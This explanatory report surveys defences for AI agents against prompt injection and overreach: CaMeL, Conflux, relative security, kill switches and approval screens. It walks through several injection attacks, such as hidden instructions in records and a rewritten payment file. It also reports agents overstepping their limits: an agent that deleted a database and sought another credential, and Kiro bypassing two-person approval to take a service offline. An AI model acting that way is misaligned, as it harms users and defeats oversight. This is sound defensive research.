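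Ownership conditions matter most to the shop because nearly all its rules concern a customer's own orders. The single prompt left out the ownership condition in 60% of the policies that needed one. Without it, the rule "customers may have refunds on their own orders" would let customers get refunds on any order.

A few errors of this kind can expose a large system. Karunanithi (2026), in *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability*, considers policies that state, for each tool, what it reads and where the data may go. If each of M confidential sources independently has probability p of getting a wrong rule, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ᴹ. With an 8% error rate, the rules block 92% of attacks however many tools there are, but the chance that some route is open rises from 22% with 3 confidential sources to 99% with 60.

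In reality, errors tend to cluster, because an author who misunderstands a policy makes the same mistake repeatedly. Karunanithi had 15 language models write such rules and found that, with 60 sources, clustering cut the chance of an open route from 99% to about 35%, but policies that did have holes had more of them. On 114 real tools, the models' rules blocked 89% of attacks, but 9 of the 15 sets left at least one route open. An attacker who can try several routes needs only one to be open, so a buyer should ask how many complete policies had no holes, as well as what share of attacks they blocked.

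The models did much better when they were given the organisation's rules. The three most capable models granted too much in 27 of 57 decisions when they had only the tool descriptions, and in none when the prompt included the exact rule. A tool's description can state that the tool reads customer addresses, but not that the shop shares them only with the courier.

Ordinary users struggle instead to commit to rules in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds set standing rules for an agent that could spend money, send messages, delete things and read private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as approval requests during a simulated day. They also blocked fewer of the agent's unauthorised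 actions than people who had no standing rules and decided on each action individually.

Nobody complains when a rule is too loose, so the shop has to look for such rules by testing the gate with requests it should refuse, such as a £60 refund, a refund to a stranger's account and a refund on another customer's order. The manager who set the rules is better placed to write these tests than the developer who coded them, because if the developer misunderstood a rule or never heard of it, the developer's tests will probably have the same gap.

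## Limiting authority by who influenced the request

ScopeGate would allow a refund prompted by a supplier's false returns policy, because the request doesn't show who influenced it. The model can't reliably supply that information either, since text alone doesn't prove who wrote it. Several designs therefore keep a record, outside the model, of what influenced the agent, and limit what the agent may do based on what it has read.

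### The dual-model pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two language models and a controller, which is ordinary software. The privileged model can request tool calls but receives text only from trusted sources, mainly the user. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools.

Suppose a user requests a summary of their latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it as $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model, stores the answer as $VAR2, and shows it to the user when the privileged model requests this. The privileged model has handled only the two variable names. Hidden instructions in the email can corrupt the summary, but they can't reach a model that can request tools.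 The quarantined model may return an answer directly to the privileged model only if the controller can check it, for instance against a fixed list of categories.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model undoes it. An attacker could also manipulate a summary to persuade the user to copy private data into a hostile website.

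Google DeepMind later pointed out another flaw. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says his address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then carries out the steps the user wanted, but sends the document to the attacker.

### How CaMeL works

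Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich designed CaMeL in 2025 to deal with this flaw. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) illustrates CaMeL with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no outside text. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language, which fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder to it.
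2. CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email and stores it in a variable. The privileged model never receives the contents.
3. The quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns a value that must have the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source. The address came from the email, so it carries the email's label too.
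5. Before the program sends the reminder, a policy function checks the call, its arguments and their labels, and either allows or denies it. A policy might allow a message only to an address the user already trusts, and otherwise ask the user.

If the email contains an attacker's address, the program still tries to send the reminder there. The policy can stop this because the label shows the address came from an untrusted email. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, each label also records who may read the value. A policy could use this to stop the shop's agent from sending one customer's address to another customer.

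*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the protection of the plan as control-flow integrity. Untrusted text can influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one. The policies protect the values that pass through the program. CaMeL's designers acknowledge that someone has to write and maintain these policies, and that users may stop reading the approval requests the policies produce.

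### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

Two groups that built competing systems reran CaMeL on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Shi and colleagues used to test Progent. *SecureClaw* (2026) covers all of AgentDojo's tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) covers only the banking tasks, with CaMeL's policies off and then on.

| Test of CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
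|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, all tasks | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2, policies off | 1 of 240 | 32 of 48 (67%) |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2, policies on | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| Garby and colleagues, MiMo-v2.5, policies off | 4 of 382 | 34 of 48 (71%) |
| Garby and colleagues, MiMo-v2.5, policies on | 0 of 357 | 18 of 48 (38%) |

With its policies on, CaMeL stopped every attack that ran to completion, but it completed only about half as many banking tasks as without them. SecureClaw completed 59 of the 97 tasks that CaMeL attempted in the first row. Both groups had an interest in showing that their own system was more useful, and the first test needed an adapter to run CaMeL, which may have lowered CaMeL's score. The banking tests still clearly show that the policies reduced task completion, because the same testers ran the same models with and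 without them.

The attack results don't show how much the labels contribute. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attack needed a step that a plan for the user's task would never contain. Writing the plan before reading anything is generally enough to defeat those attacks. Labels and policies matter for the other 47, where the plan already includes the kind of call the attacker wants.

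Even the fixed plan failed in one task when the policies were off. The user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the privileged model wrote a loop that could run whichever tool the file named. Anyone who controlled the file could then use all of those tools, because a plan made from the user's request alone is only as restrictive as that request.

### What later systems changed

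Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's labelling. For example, a program could set a marker to "rich" and change it to "not rich" only if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the marker never changes, so the interpreter doesn't label it as derived from the balance. The program can then send an outsider a message that depends on the marker, which reveals that the balance is high. An outsider can't normally write the program, so this matters mainly if a program happens to have that structure.

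Their alternative, LLMbda, is a small programming language for agents. They proved in Lean, a proof checker, that its interpreter tracks such influences correctly. Randori, an agent built with LLMbda, completed 36 of 48 banking tasks with GPT-5.2 while its checks were on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs.

Randori keeps more of its usefulness partly because its planner can declare, before the agent reads anything, that it will accept a particular untrusted value. When Garby and colleagues removed this option, completed tasks fell from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5. Some tasks require an agent to trust outside text, and the declaration at least lets an auditor see that trust.

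CaMeL was designed for a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that its protection can fail when several CaMeL agents work together. In their test, a user asks a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database agent fetches the records, which contain a hidden instruction to email them to an outsider. The coordinating agent treats the records as untrusted but puts the summary into its instructions to a notification agent. That agent treats everything in the instructions as coming from its user, so it plans an extra step and emails the applicants' data to the outsider.

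The proposed remedy, Multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction, which can't contain anything derived from a tool's output, and untrusted values, which are sent separately with their labels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, an average of 12.9% of attacks across five models succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with Multi-CaMeL. None of these tests used policies, so they measure only the protection of the plan.

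The drop in task completion may shrink as models improve. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by another 0.85 points for those two models. This is probably because stronger models are better at writing code for a tool's output before seeing it, which CaMeL's planner has to do.

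### The rule in Conflux

CaMeL's policies are separate programs that someone has to write for each tool. Conflux, which Buckley and Schroeder de Witt proposed in November 2026, takes its limits from the permissions an organisation already keeps for its staff and other users. Its rule applies to everyone whose information influenced a request. Let C(a) be the set of principals whose information reached the model or the arguments of action a, and let P(u, a) mean that principal u currently has permission for that action. The action may go ahead only if

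C(a) is known, C(a) ≠ ∅, and P(u, a) holds for every u ∈ C(a).

The agent's authority is therefore the overlap between the permissions of everyone in the set. If any input has no recorded author, the whole set counts as unknown and Conflux refuses the action. The set must also not be empty. Otherwise, a request with no recorded influence would pass, because a statement about every member of an empty set is automatically true.

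The idea is related to a rule from the 1970s, under which a program loses rights when it reads less trustworthy data. The older rule gives the program a single trust level, whereas Conflux keeps the identity of each person, so someone can be trusted for one action and not for another.

In Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record with the status given in a report Ben wrote. Ava's request determines the tool and the record, and Ben's report supplies only the new status. Both influenced the update, so C(a) = {Ava, Ben}.

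| Author of the report | May that author update customer records? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | Yes | The update goes ahead |
| Ben | No | Conflux refuses it |
| Not recorded | Unknown | Conflux refuses it |

If the agent made the change in the middle row for Ava, Ben would determine what a customer record says without having permission to edit it. The refusal prevents this, though it may seem excessive because Ava could have read the report and made the same change herself. CaMeL could handle the request differently. Its plan would come from Ava, Ben's report could not add any steps, and the developer's policy would determine whether a status from Ben may go into the record.

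### What the theorem assumes

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove, under five assumptions, that Conflux's rule allows an action only if everyone who influenced it has permission for it.

1. Every action with an outside effect goes through the check.
2. The record includes everyone who influenced the request, including anyone who affected the choice of tool, recipient or step. Copying text must not remove its original author.
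3. The software actually applies the rule.
4. The action that runs is the one the software checked, and nobody's permissions change between the final check and the action.
5. The set of influencing principals is known and not empty.

Given these assumptions, the conclusion follows almost directly from the rule, so most of the difficulty is in making the assumptions true. The theorem doesn't show that any working program satisfies them.

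Conflux's runs on AgentDojo used small models and tested only reading, not actions with outside effects. They therefore don't show how well Conflux blocks harmful actions or how much useful work it would prevent.

The theorem also doesn't cover messages, which Conflux handles with separate checks on who may see what. For the support agent, the theorem therefore doesn't rule out an email containing another customer's address.

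### Refunds under this rule

Suppose a customer writes to the shop that a parcel arrived late and asks for £20 back. Both the shop, which wrote the standing instructions, and the customer have influenced the agent's refund request. The shop may issue refunds but the customer may not, so the rule blocks the request. It would also block a refund based on a supplier's false returns policy. But it blocks refunds for honest customers as well as dishonest ones, so the agent can no longer do part of its job. The shop has three ways to allow justified refunds.

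| Way out | How the refund happens | What the shop has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit delegation | A manager gives customers permission to obtain refunds of up to £50 on their own late orders | The terms of the grant, and the sign-in that shows which orders are the customer's |
| Independent verification | The customer may only ask for a check, and a fixed program refunds the order if the courier's records show that it was late | The program, the courier's records and everyone who can edit them |
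| Human approval | An employee reviews the order, amount and destination, and issues the refund | The employee's attention, and the accuracy of what the screen shows |

Delegation makes refunds fast, but it also lets a customer get one by lying about an order that the grant covers. The grant has to include the £50 limit, because a general permission to issue refunds doesn't restrict the amount or the order. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt specify grants that name the action and the resource, can expire, and never exceed the authority of the person who gives them. Conflux's running software doesn't support these grants yet, so for now the shop would have to change its ordinary permission records.

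Verification is better when a reliable record exists. The customer's claim starts the check but doesn't determine its result, as long as the program takes its facts from records the customer can't edit. A delivery note isn't such a record, because customers write those themselves. The program is a deputy like Hardy's compiler, because it uses the shop's authority to refund an order at a customer's request. The shop therefore has to make sure the program's fixed conditions don't let customers misuse that authority.

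No record will show whether a vase arrived broken, so an employee may have to decide from a photograph. In Conflux, approval can't supply a permission that someone in the set lacks, so the employee would have to issue the refund as a new request on their own authority. The shop would then have to accept that the employee's judgment replaces the customer's influence, and a quick click on "approve" is a poor basis for accepting that.

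### Reading order

Under Conflux's rule, reading another person's text can reduce the agent's authority but never increase it. The order in which an agent reads and acts therefore affects how much it can do. Suppose the shop's manager has approved a batch of refunds. If the agent issues them before it reads the day's tickets, only the manager and the shop have influenced them. If it reads the tickets first, every customer who wrote one also counts as an influence, and Conflux blocks the refunds even though the manager approved them.

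The harness could also read the tickets in a separate session whose text never reaches the one that issues refunds. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call this kind of planning "exposure planning". Separating the sessions can't help when one action needs information from both, such as a refund whose amount comes from the customer's ticket.

The order of steps also matters in designs that remove a tool after the agent reads untrusted text. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, considers an agent that reads an outsider's email, then reads a secret, and then gives up its tool for sending messages. An instruction in the email can make the agent send the secret before the tool is gone. If the agent gives up the tool after reading the email but before reading the secret, it can still send private data already in its memory, so it has to give up the tool before it reads the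 email.

An agent that handles one ticket after another needs its tools back for each new one. Dongol shows that if the harness restores them while an old email is still in the context, that email can cause a leak later. The harness should restore the tools only in a new session. If that session loads saved notes that contain untrusted text, the harness must remove the tools again.

### When the record of influence is wrong

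Suppose an attacker writes a document, and Ava copies its text into a new one. If the system records only Ava as the author, the set won't include the attacker, and Conflux may allow an action that the attacker has no permission to take. The shop would have the same problem if an employee pasted a supplier's false rule into the returns policy.

Someone can also influence an agent without writing anything it reads. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe an attacker who controls a gateway that passes messages to the agent, and who delivers a genuine message from one person but holds back a conflicting one from another. The record correctly names the author of the delivered message but omits the attacker, whose choice changed what the agent did. The theorem doesn't apply to that run.

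Bhattarai and Vu would fill these gaps by having a trusted program attach each label through an authenticated channel. An agent can't fill them by reporting which passage influenced it, because that report would also be model output.

A system that is unsure who wrote something can record everyone who might have, but this blocks useful work. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt compared three ways of keeping this record by simulating cases of delegation without a language model.

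| Who goes into the record | Average size of the set | Safe tasks completed | Vulnerable cases left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the person who made the request | 1.00 | 208 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
| Everyone who might have written something | 8.62 | 173 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
| Authenticated contributors | 3.08 | 208 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

Accurately recording who wrote each piece of text was enough to avoid both problems in these cases. This may be much harder in an office, where people forward emails, merge documents and share accounts. Even with an accurate record, a general assistant that reads widely could end up with almost no authority, because there are few actions that everyone whose text it has read is allowed to take.

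### Corrupting an answer without changing the plan

An attacker can sometimes do enough damage by putting a false value in an existing step of the agent's plan, without adding a step. Both successful attacks on Randori worked this way. The user asked the agent to make the payment described in a text file, and the attacker replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent read the file and made one payment, as planned, but the money went to the attacker. Garby and colleagues report that the same attack succeeded against CaMeL in its original evaluation, and that CaMeL's designers consider it outside their threat model. Blocking the attack would also have meant refusing the payment the user wanted, because the user had asked the agent to trust the file.

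A false answer can also make the plan take the wrong branch. The shop's plan might use the quarantined model to check whether a ticket describes a damaged item, and propose a refund if the answer is yes. A hostile ticket can make the model answer yes, and the plan then proposes the refund even though its code hasn't changed.

Conflux would count the file's author and the customer as influences in these cases, so it would refuse the payment or the refund if they lacked permission for it. It doesn't check whether a permitted person is telling the truth. If Ben is allowed to update customer records and falsely reports that a problem is fixed, the agent may enter the false status. Conflux also permits an action influenced by an attacker who already has the right to take that action.

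### Which guarantee holds against which attacker

Dongol defines a leak caused by prompt injection by comparing the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and controls but never obeys untrusted text. An agent is relatively secure if an attacker can't use it to tell apart any two values of the user's private data that the reference agent would keep indistinguishable.

For example, Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An injected instruction to send the calendar causes no leak under this definition, because the attacker could have obtained the calendar with a genuine request. If an injection makes the agent include a password-reset code, that is a leak, because no genuine request would have revealed the code.

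Whether a design is secure depends on what the attacker can see and do. Dongol analysed 25 small example agents, and the proof checker Isabelle verified the results. The table gives some of these results.

| Design | Attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Markers around untrusted text | Can make the model ignore the markers | Leaks |
| Two models without labels | Can corrupt the quarantined model's answer | Leaks private notes into a reply |
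| Two models with labels and a check on messages | Can corrupt the answer, but sees only messages that get through | No leak, but the honest reply is blocked too |
| The same design | Also sees the contents of refused messages | Leaks |
| The same design, but the plan sends 1 or 0 depending on the answer | Can corrupt the answer | Leaks one fact about the notes |
| Tools removed before untrusted text arrives | Each injection requests one call to a removed tool | No leak, whatever the plan |
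| The same design | An injection can overwrite a value that the plan later sends | Leaks |
| User approves the next message, whatever it contains | Injects a different message before the planned one | Leaks |
| User approves the exact message | Sees the contents and order of messages | No leak |
| The same design | Also sees when messages arrive | Can learn whether a secret matches the approved message |

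An agent that sends 1 or 0 depending on private notes leaks information about those notes, even though both numbers are public. Dongol's model misses this leak because its labels don't track what determined the choice between the two values. CaMeL has a strict mode that also labels values with the conditions that led to them, which should fix this, but Dongol didn't model it.

The guarantee for removing tools also assumes that when the model obeys doesn't depend on a secret or on the check's earlier answers. The proof doesn't cover a search engine run by the attacker, because its replies could depend on private data in the agent's query.

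Relative security sometimes accepts more disclosure than a user would want. Suppose an agent normally tells outsiders only whether their guess at a secret number is right. If an injection makes it reveal the number, the agent still counts as secure, because for any two numbers there is some guess that would tell them apart. Dongol gives a stricter definition that rejects this case. An agent that can do nothing is secure under either definition, so a buyer also has to check that the agent completes its tasks.

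The shop's agent can't give up its email tool when it reads a ticket, because its job is to reply. If it can instead look up only the signed-in customer's orders and write only to that customer, a hostile ticket may still make it reveal order details, but only those the same customer could have obtained by asking. Relative security would allow this for the same reason it allows the calendar. Preventing a fraudulent refund requires a different protection, such as Conflux's rule, because Dongol's definition covers leaks, not harmful actions.

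## Making actions possible to stop, revoke and undo

The shop's agent has to answer customers and propose refunds, so some harmful requests will pass every check. A rule that allows refunds of up to £50 on a customer's own order also allows an undeserved £50 refund. The shop can still limit the harm if a person or a program can step in before the effect becomes permanent, or repair the damage afterwards.

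### When each safeguard acts

| Safeguard | When it acts | Example at the shop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Before the effect starts | An employee releases each refund over £30 | The employee may approve without reading |
| Draft or holding period | After the agent has finished its part, before the effect is final | Refunds wait an hour before the money moves | The refund goes ahead if nobody looks |
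| Rate or total limit that halts the run | During the run | The agent halts after 20 refunds in an hour | The first 20 refunds have already happened |
| Stopping the agent and revoking its credentials | During the run, once someone has noticed a problem | An employee ends the session and cancels the payment token | Other systems may finish work they have accepted |
| Reversal or compensation | After the effect | The shop cancels a shipment or asks for money back | Nobody can recall information |

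Approvals and holding periods have opposite defaults. An action that needs approval doesn't happen if nobody answers the request, whereas a held refund goes to the customer when the hour ends if nobody looks at it. A holding period therefore suits actions that are usually right and whose mistakes someone will probably spot. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. An action that could do serious harm should wait for an answer, however long that takes.

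### The timing condition

Once an action has started, a person can prevent lasting harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to take hold < time until the effect is irreversible.

In the table, the nine seconds come from the PocketOS deletion, and the other times are illustrative.

| Action | Notice | Decide | Stop takes hold | Total | Irreversible after | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
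| Deleting a database with no way to restore it | 5 seconds | 16 seconds | 2 seconds | 23 seconds | 9 seconds | No |
| Refund held for an hour, in office hours | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 1 minute | 31 minutes | 60 minutes | Yes |
| The same refund on a Saturday night | 33 hours | 20 minutes | 1 minute | Over 33 hours | 60 minutes | No |
| Private file shared by a public link | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 21 minutes | When the first stranger opens it | Probably not |

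Someone watching the screen still couldn't stop the deletion in time. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) found that people took a median of 16 seconds to approve or reject an agent's actions, even for the shortest prompt. Faster alerts can't make up for that delay. The company has to require approval before the deletion starts, or keep the deleted data for days before erasing it permanently.

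The refund passes the test only while somebody is at work. The shop could lengthen the hold at weekends or release held refunds only in office hours.

The shop can disable the link to the shared file, but this doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded. The shop may not know when the first stranger opened the file. The safe assumption is that a disclosure is irreversible immediately, so only measures that take effect beforehand can be relied on.

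Each part of the condition has failed in publicly reported incidents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 such incidents, involving systems that range from chatbots to agents that work alone. In 60 incidents, a failure was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop it, and 54 of these involved systems acting with high autonomy. In 42, an attempt to stop the system or hand over to a person failed, as when Yue's messages from her phone didn't stop the deletions. A separate category, also of 42 incidents, covers harm that the people affected could not undo or repair. An incident can appear in more than one category, and the counts cover only what journalists and others reported, so they don't show how common each failure is.

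### Automatic halts

Software can detect that a limit has been reached and respond almost immediately. If the next refund would exceed the shop's cap on total refunds, the software could block only that refund, but a deceived agent would then keep working and might use its email tool instead. Halting the whole run cuts off every tool at once.

Halts also stop agents that are merely stuck. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how agents had handled delegated work. They found 6,623 instances. The largest category, with 1,017, was agents that kept running or using resources without making progress. A limit on steps, running time or spending would end such a run even if every action was harmless.

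The threshold is a compromise, because it can also block legitimate refunds. Suppose the shop normally issues five refunds an hour and halts the agent at 20. A courier strike could bring 30 justified claims in an hour and shut the agent down when customers most need it. An attacker who knew the threshold might also trip it to keep honest customers waiting. OpenAI advises companies to document in advance what is required to resume operation. Without such a rule, an impatient employee may restart the agent with the hostile ticket still in its queue.

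### Stopping the agent and revoking its authority

Ending an agent's session stops the model from making new requests, but other programs can still use the credentials they hold. Revoking a credential makes services refuse it, but doesn't stop the agent from using its other tools. OpenAI therefore treats stopping and revoking as separate operations and wants response teams to be able to do both.

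In a hypothetical case, an agent passes a batch of 40 wrong refunds to a separate refund program, which sends them to the payment provider at a rate of one a minute. The provider pays each refund 15 minutes after accepting it.

| Time | Event | Refunds sent | Refunds paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The authorization service issues a payment token that is valid for an hour | 0 | 0 |
| 10:05 | The agent gives the batch and the token to the refund program | 0 | 0 |
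| 10:10 | An employee notices the mistake and stops the agent | 5 | 0 |
| 10:20 | The employee realises that refunds are still going out and revokes the token | 15 | 0 |
| 10:25 | The provider learns of the revocation and refuses further requests | 20 | 5 |
| 10:40 | The provider pays the last refund it had accepted | 20 | 20 |
| 11:00 | The token would have expired | 20 | 20 |

Stopping the agent at 10:10 did not affect the payments because the agent had already finished its part. The revocation stopped the refund program from sending 20 of the 40 refunds, which it would otherwise have sent before the token expired. At 10:25 the employee could also have asked the provider to cancel the 15 refunds it had accepted but not yet paid, which would have left only five. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) likewise states that once a request has been submitted, only the service carrying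 it out can prevent its effect.

Revoking the payment token before stopping the agent is also risky, because the agent may look for another credential, as the one at PocketOS did.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an operator who takes every step that seems necessary to stop an agent's task. The agent has already queued a message and made a reservation with a supplier. The operator receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the token that started it, and sees the agent's process end. A remote program then reads the queued message and completes the reservation.

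The proposed remedy adds a barrier at each service that could still produce an effect, and tracks every piece of work handed from one system to another. In a small scripted test, a scheduled action went through in all three runs without the barrier and was blocked in both runs with it. The system can report that the shutdown is complete, incomplete or undetermined, and it never treats a lack of response as success. The method can't cover a service that offers no way to check or block pending work.

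The five minutes between 10:20 and 10:25 in the example come from a choice about how services check tokens. If the provider asks the authorization service about every token, revocation takes effect almost immediately, but every payment takes slightly longer. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers the slower payments acceptable in most cases. The alternative is to issue tokens that last about five minutes and make agents renew them. The shop can then cut off access by refusing the next renewal, though a token already issued still works until it expires.

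Surapani and colleagues list several reasons to revoke an agent's access besides a visible attack: the end of a task, a change of model or prompt, the removal of a tool, and unusual patterns of calls. They recommend separate "suspended" and "retired" states, both distinct from deletion. The shop could then suspend an agent during an investigation without losing the records of what the agent did.

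### Stop buttons that don't stop

An agent may still cause further effects after an operator pauses or cancels it. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested for this in six open-source frameworks for building agents, using small programs without a language model. In all five of the frameworks that can pause an action for approval, a second action that started in the same step went ahead during the pause. A reviewer who then rejected the step was too late to prevent the second action.

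Khan also found actions that took effect after the operator had cancelled the run or the time limit had passed, and some that ran twice when the agent resumed. With real models in control, an action took effect despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more realistic customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so the flaw did not appear. A company could test its agent thoroughly and discover the problem only when an attacker got the agent to take two actions at once.

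Khan's solution is a gate outside the framework that holds each action until someone decides whether to allow it, and rejects late actions from a cancelled run. It blocked every violation found in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change. It works only if every action with an outside effect passes through it.

Communication standards don't guarantee that work stops either. According to *Airlock* (2026), a comparison of agents' built-in controls, the Model Context Protocol lets an operator cancel a request, but the receiving program "is not obligated to actually stop the work". CrewAI, one of the frameworks Khan tested, has time and step limits but no stop or cancel command. The agent's own screen may show "cancelled" while the work continues, so a buyer needs to measure how long a stop takes by checking the affected system.

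### What an approver must see

A useful approval request includes the effect, the resource, the destination and the amount. The shop's employee can see that a refund is going to a different account from the one the customer used if the request reads "Pay £20 for order 5120 to the account ending in 0999; the customer paid from the account ending in 1881", but not if it reads "Allow the refund tool?"

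Sometimes even these facts are not enough, because the harm depends on earlier steps. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so to spot the problem the reviewer has to know what is in the file and what the user originally allowed.

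Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers one of four approval screens. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's limits and a log of every step as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
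| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more of the facts. The advantage of stating the consequence is less certain, because the 95% interval for the difference between the last two screens runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. People using the best screen still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions. They may have been more alert than an employee would be, because half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, whereas an employee might see hundreds of safe ones in a row.

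The action that runs must be the one the reviewer approved. European payment rules tie a payer's approval to a specific amount and payee. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue in *Approve What, Exactly?* that a reviewer's approval of an agent's action should likewise be valid only for the exact action shown.

An agent should not be able to approve its own actions. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe an incident at Amazon in which the coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access. That access let Kiro bypass a rule that two people must approve production changes, and Kiro took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

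Rejecting a message also doesn't undo what the agent has read. If an employee rejects a draft that includes a customer's purchase history, the history is still in the agent's context and may be in its logs and saved notes. To control what the agent reads, the shop has to require approval before the lookup. If the agent has already read too much, the harness can discard the session and any notes from it. This prevents later leaks through the agent but can't recall anything it has already sent.

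### The study of user-written policies

Yan's finding that people with standing rules blocked fewer unauthorised actions comes from an August 2026 study of 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. They all supervised the same simulated agent through a scripted day of email, travel and personal tasks. The day's goals required 11 of the 18 actions the agent attempted. The other seven were unauthorised, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

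One group of participants approved or rejected every action. In a second group, a language model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or reading private information. Actions outside those categories ran automatically.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User-written rules |
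|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreaching actions approved when the participant was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer overreaching actions than the group that decided on everything. The gap with the model-review group was 14.5 points but was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Completion rates for the required actions stayed high in all three groups. Participants also felt equally in control across the groups, so their sense of control did not indicate how well they were protected.

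The rules failed mainly because they put off the decision until the agent asked. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in that group, participants had personally approved 133, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked every overreaching action without blocking any required one, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it, while 23 chose "ask".

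The study doesn't show why people with rules approved more of what they were shown. They saw only the actions their own "ask" rules covered, so the approval rates in the table are for somewhat different decisions. No real money or data was at risk, and some of the overreaching actions may have been welcome. For example, between 84% and 100% of those asked approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. The results give reason to doubt that offering "ask" as a middle option makes users safer. They are weaker evidence against rules written by someone who knows the job, such as the manager who sets the shop's refund limits.

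### Fewer approvals in better places

Constant approval requests can lead people to switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear.

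Agents that ask for approval too rarely also cause trouble. Mittal and colleagues counted 276 instances of agents taking consequential actions without asking, and 81 of agents asking when they should have proceeded. These counts don't mean that failing to ask is more than three times as common, because people are more likely to post about a deleted folder than about a needless question. In a follow-up with 73 experienced users, the number of Reddit reports in a category had almost no relation to how many participants had experienced that failure.

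Agents in AuthorizationBench that consulted the user also overstepped less often, though the benchmark's simulated user never approved a forbidden action. Asking about the right actions is a better target than asking more or less often. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used an agent for five everyday tasks. They most wanted it to ask before emailing a professor (4.65 out of 5). Checking which file to hand in for a grade had higher stakes, but they could verify the answer themselves. Some students regretted delegating even when the result was good, because the agent had acted without showing them what it would do. The sample is small and unusually technical, but the finding fits the timing condition, since an email can't be undone once it is sent.

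*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. The shop might always block refunds to an unknown account, allow status updates on the customer's own order, and ask an employee about a refund for a broken vase.

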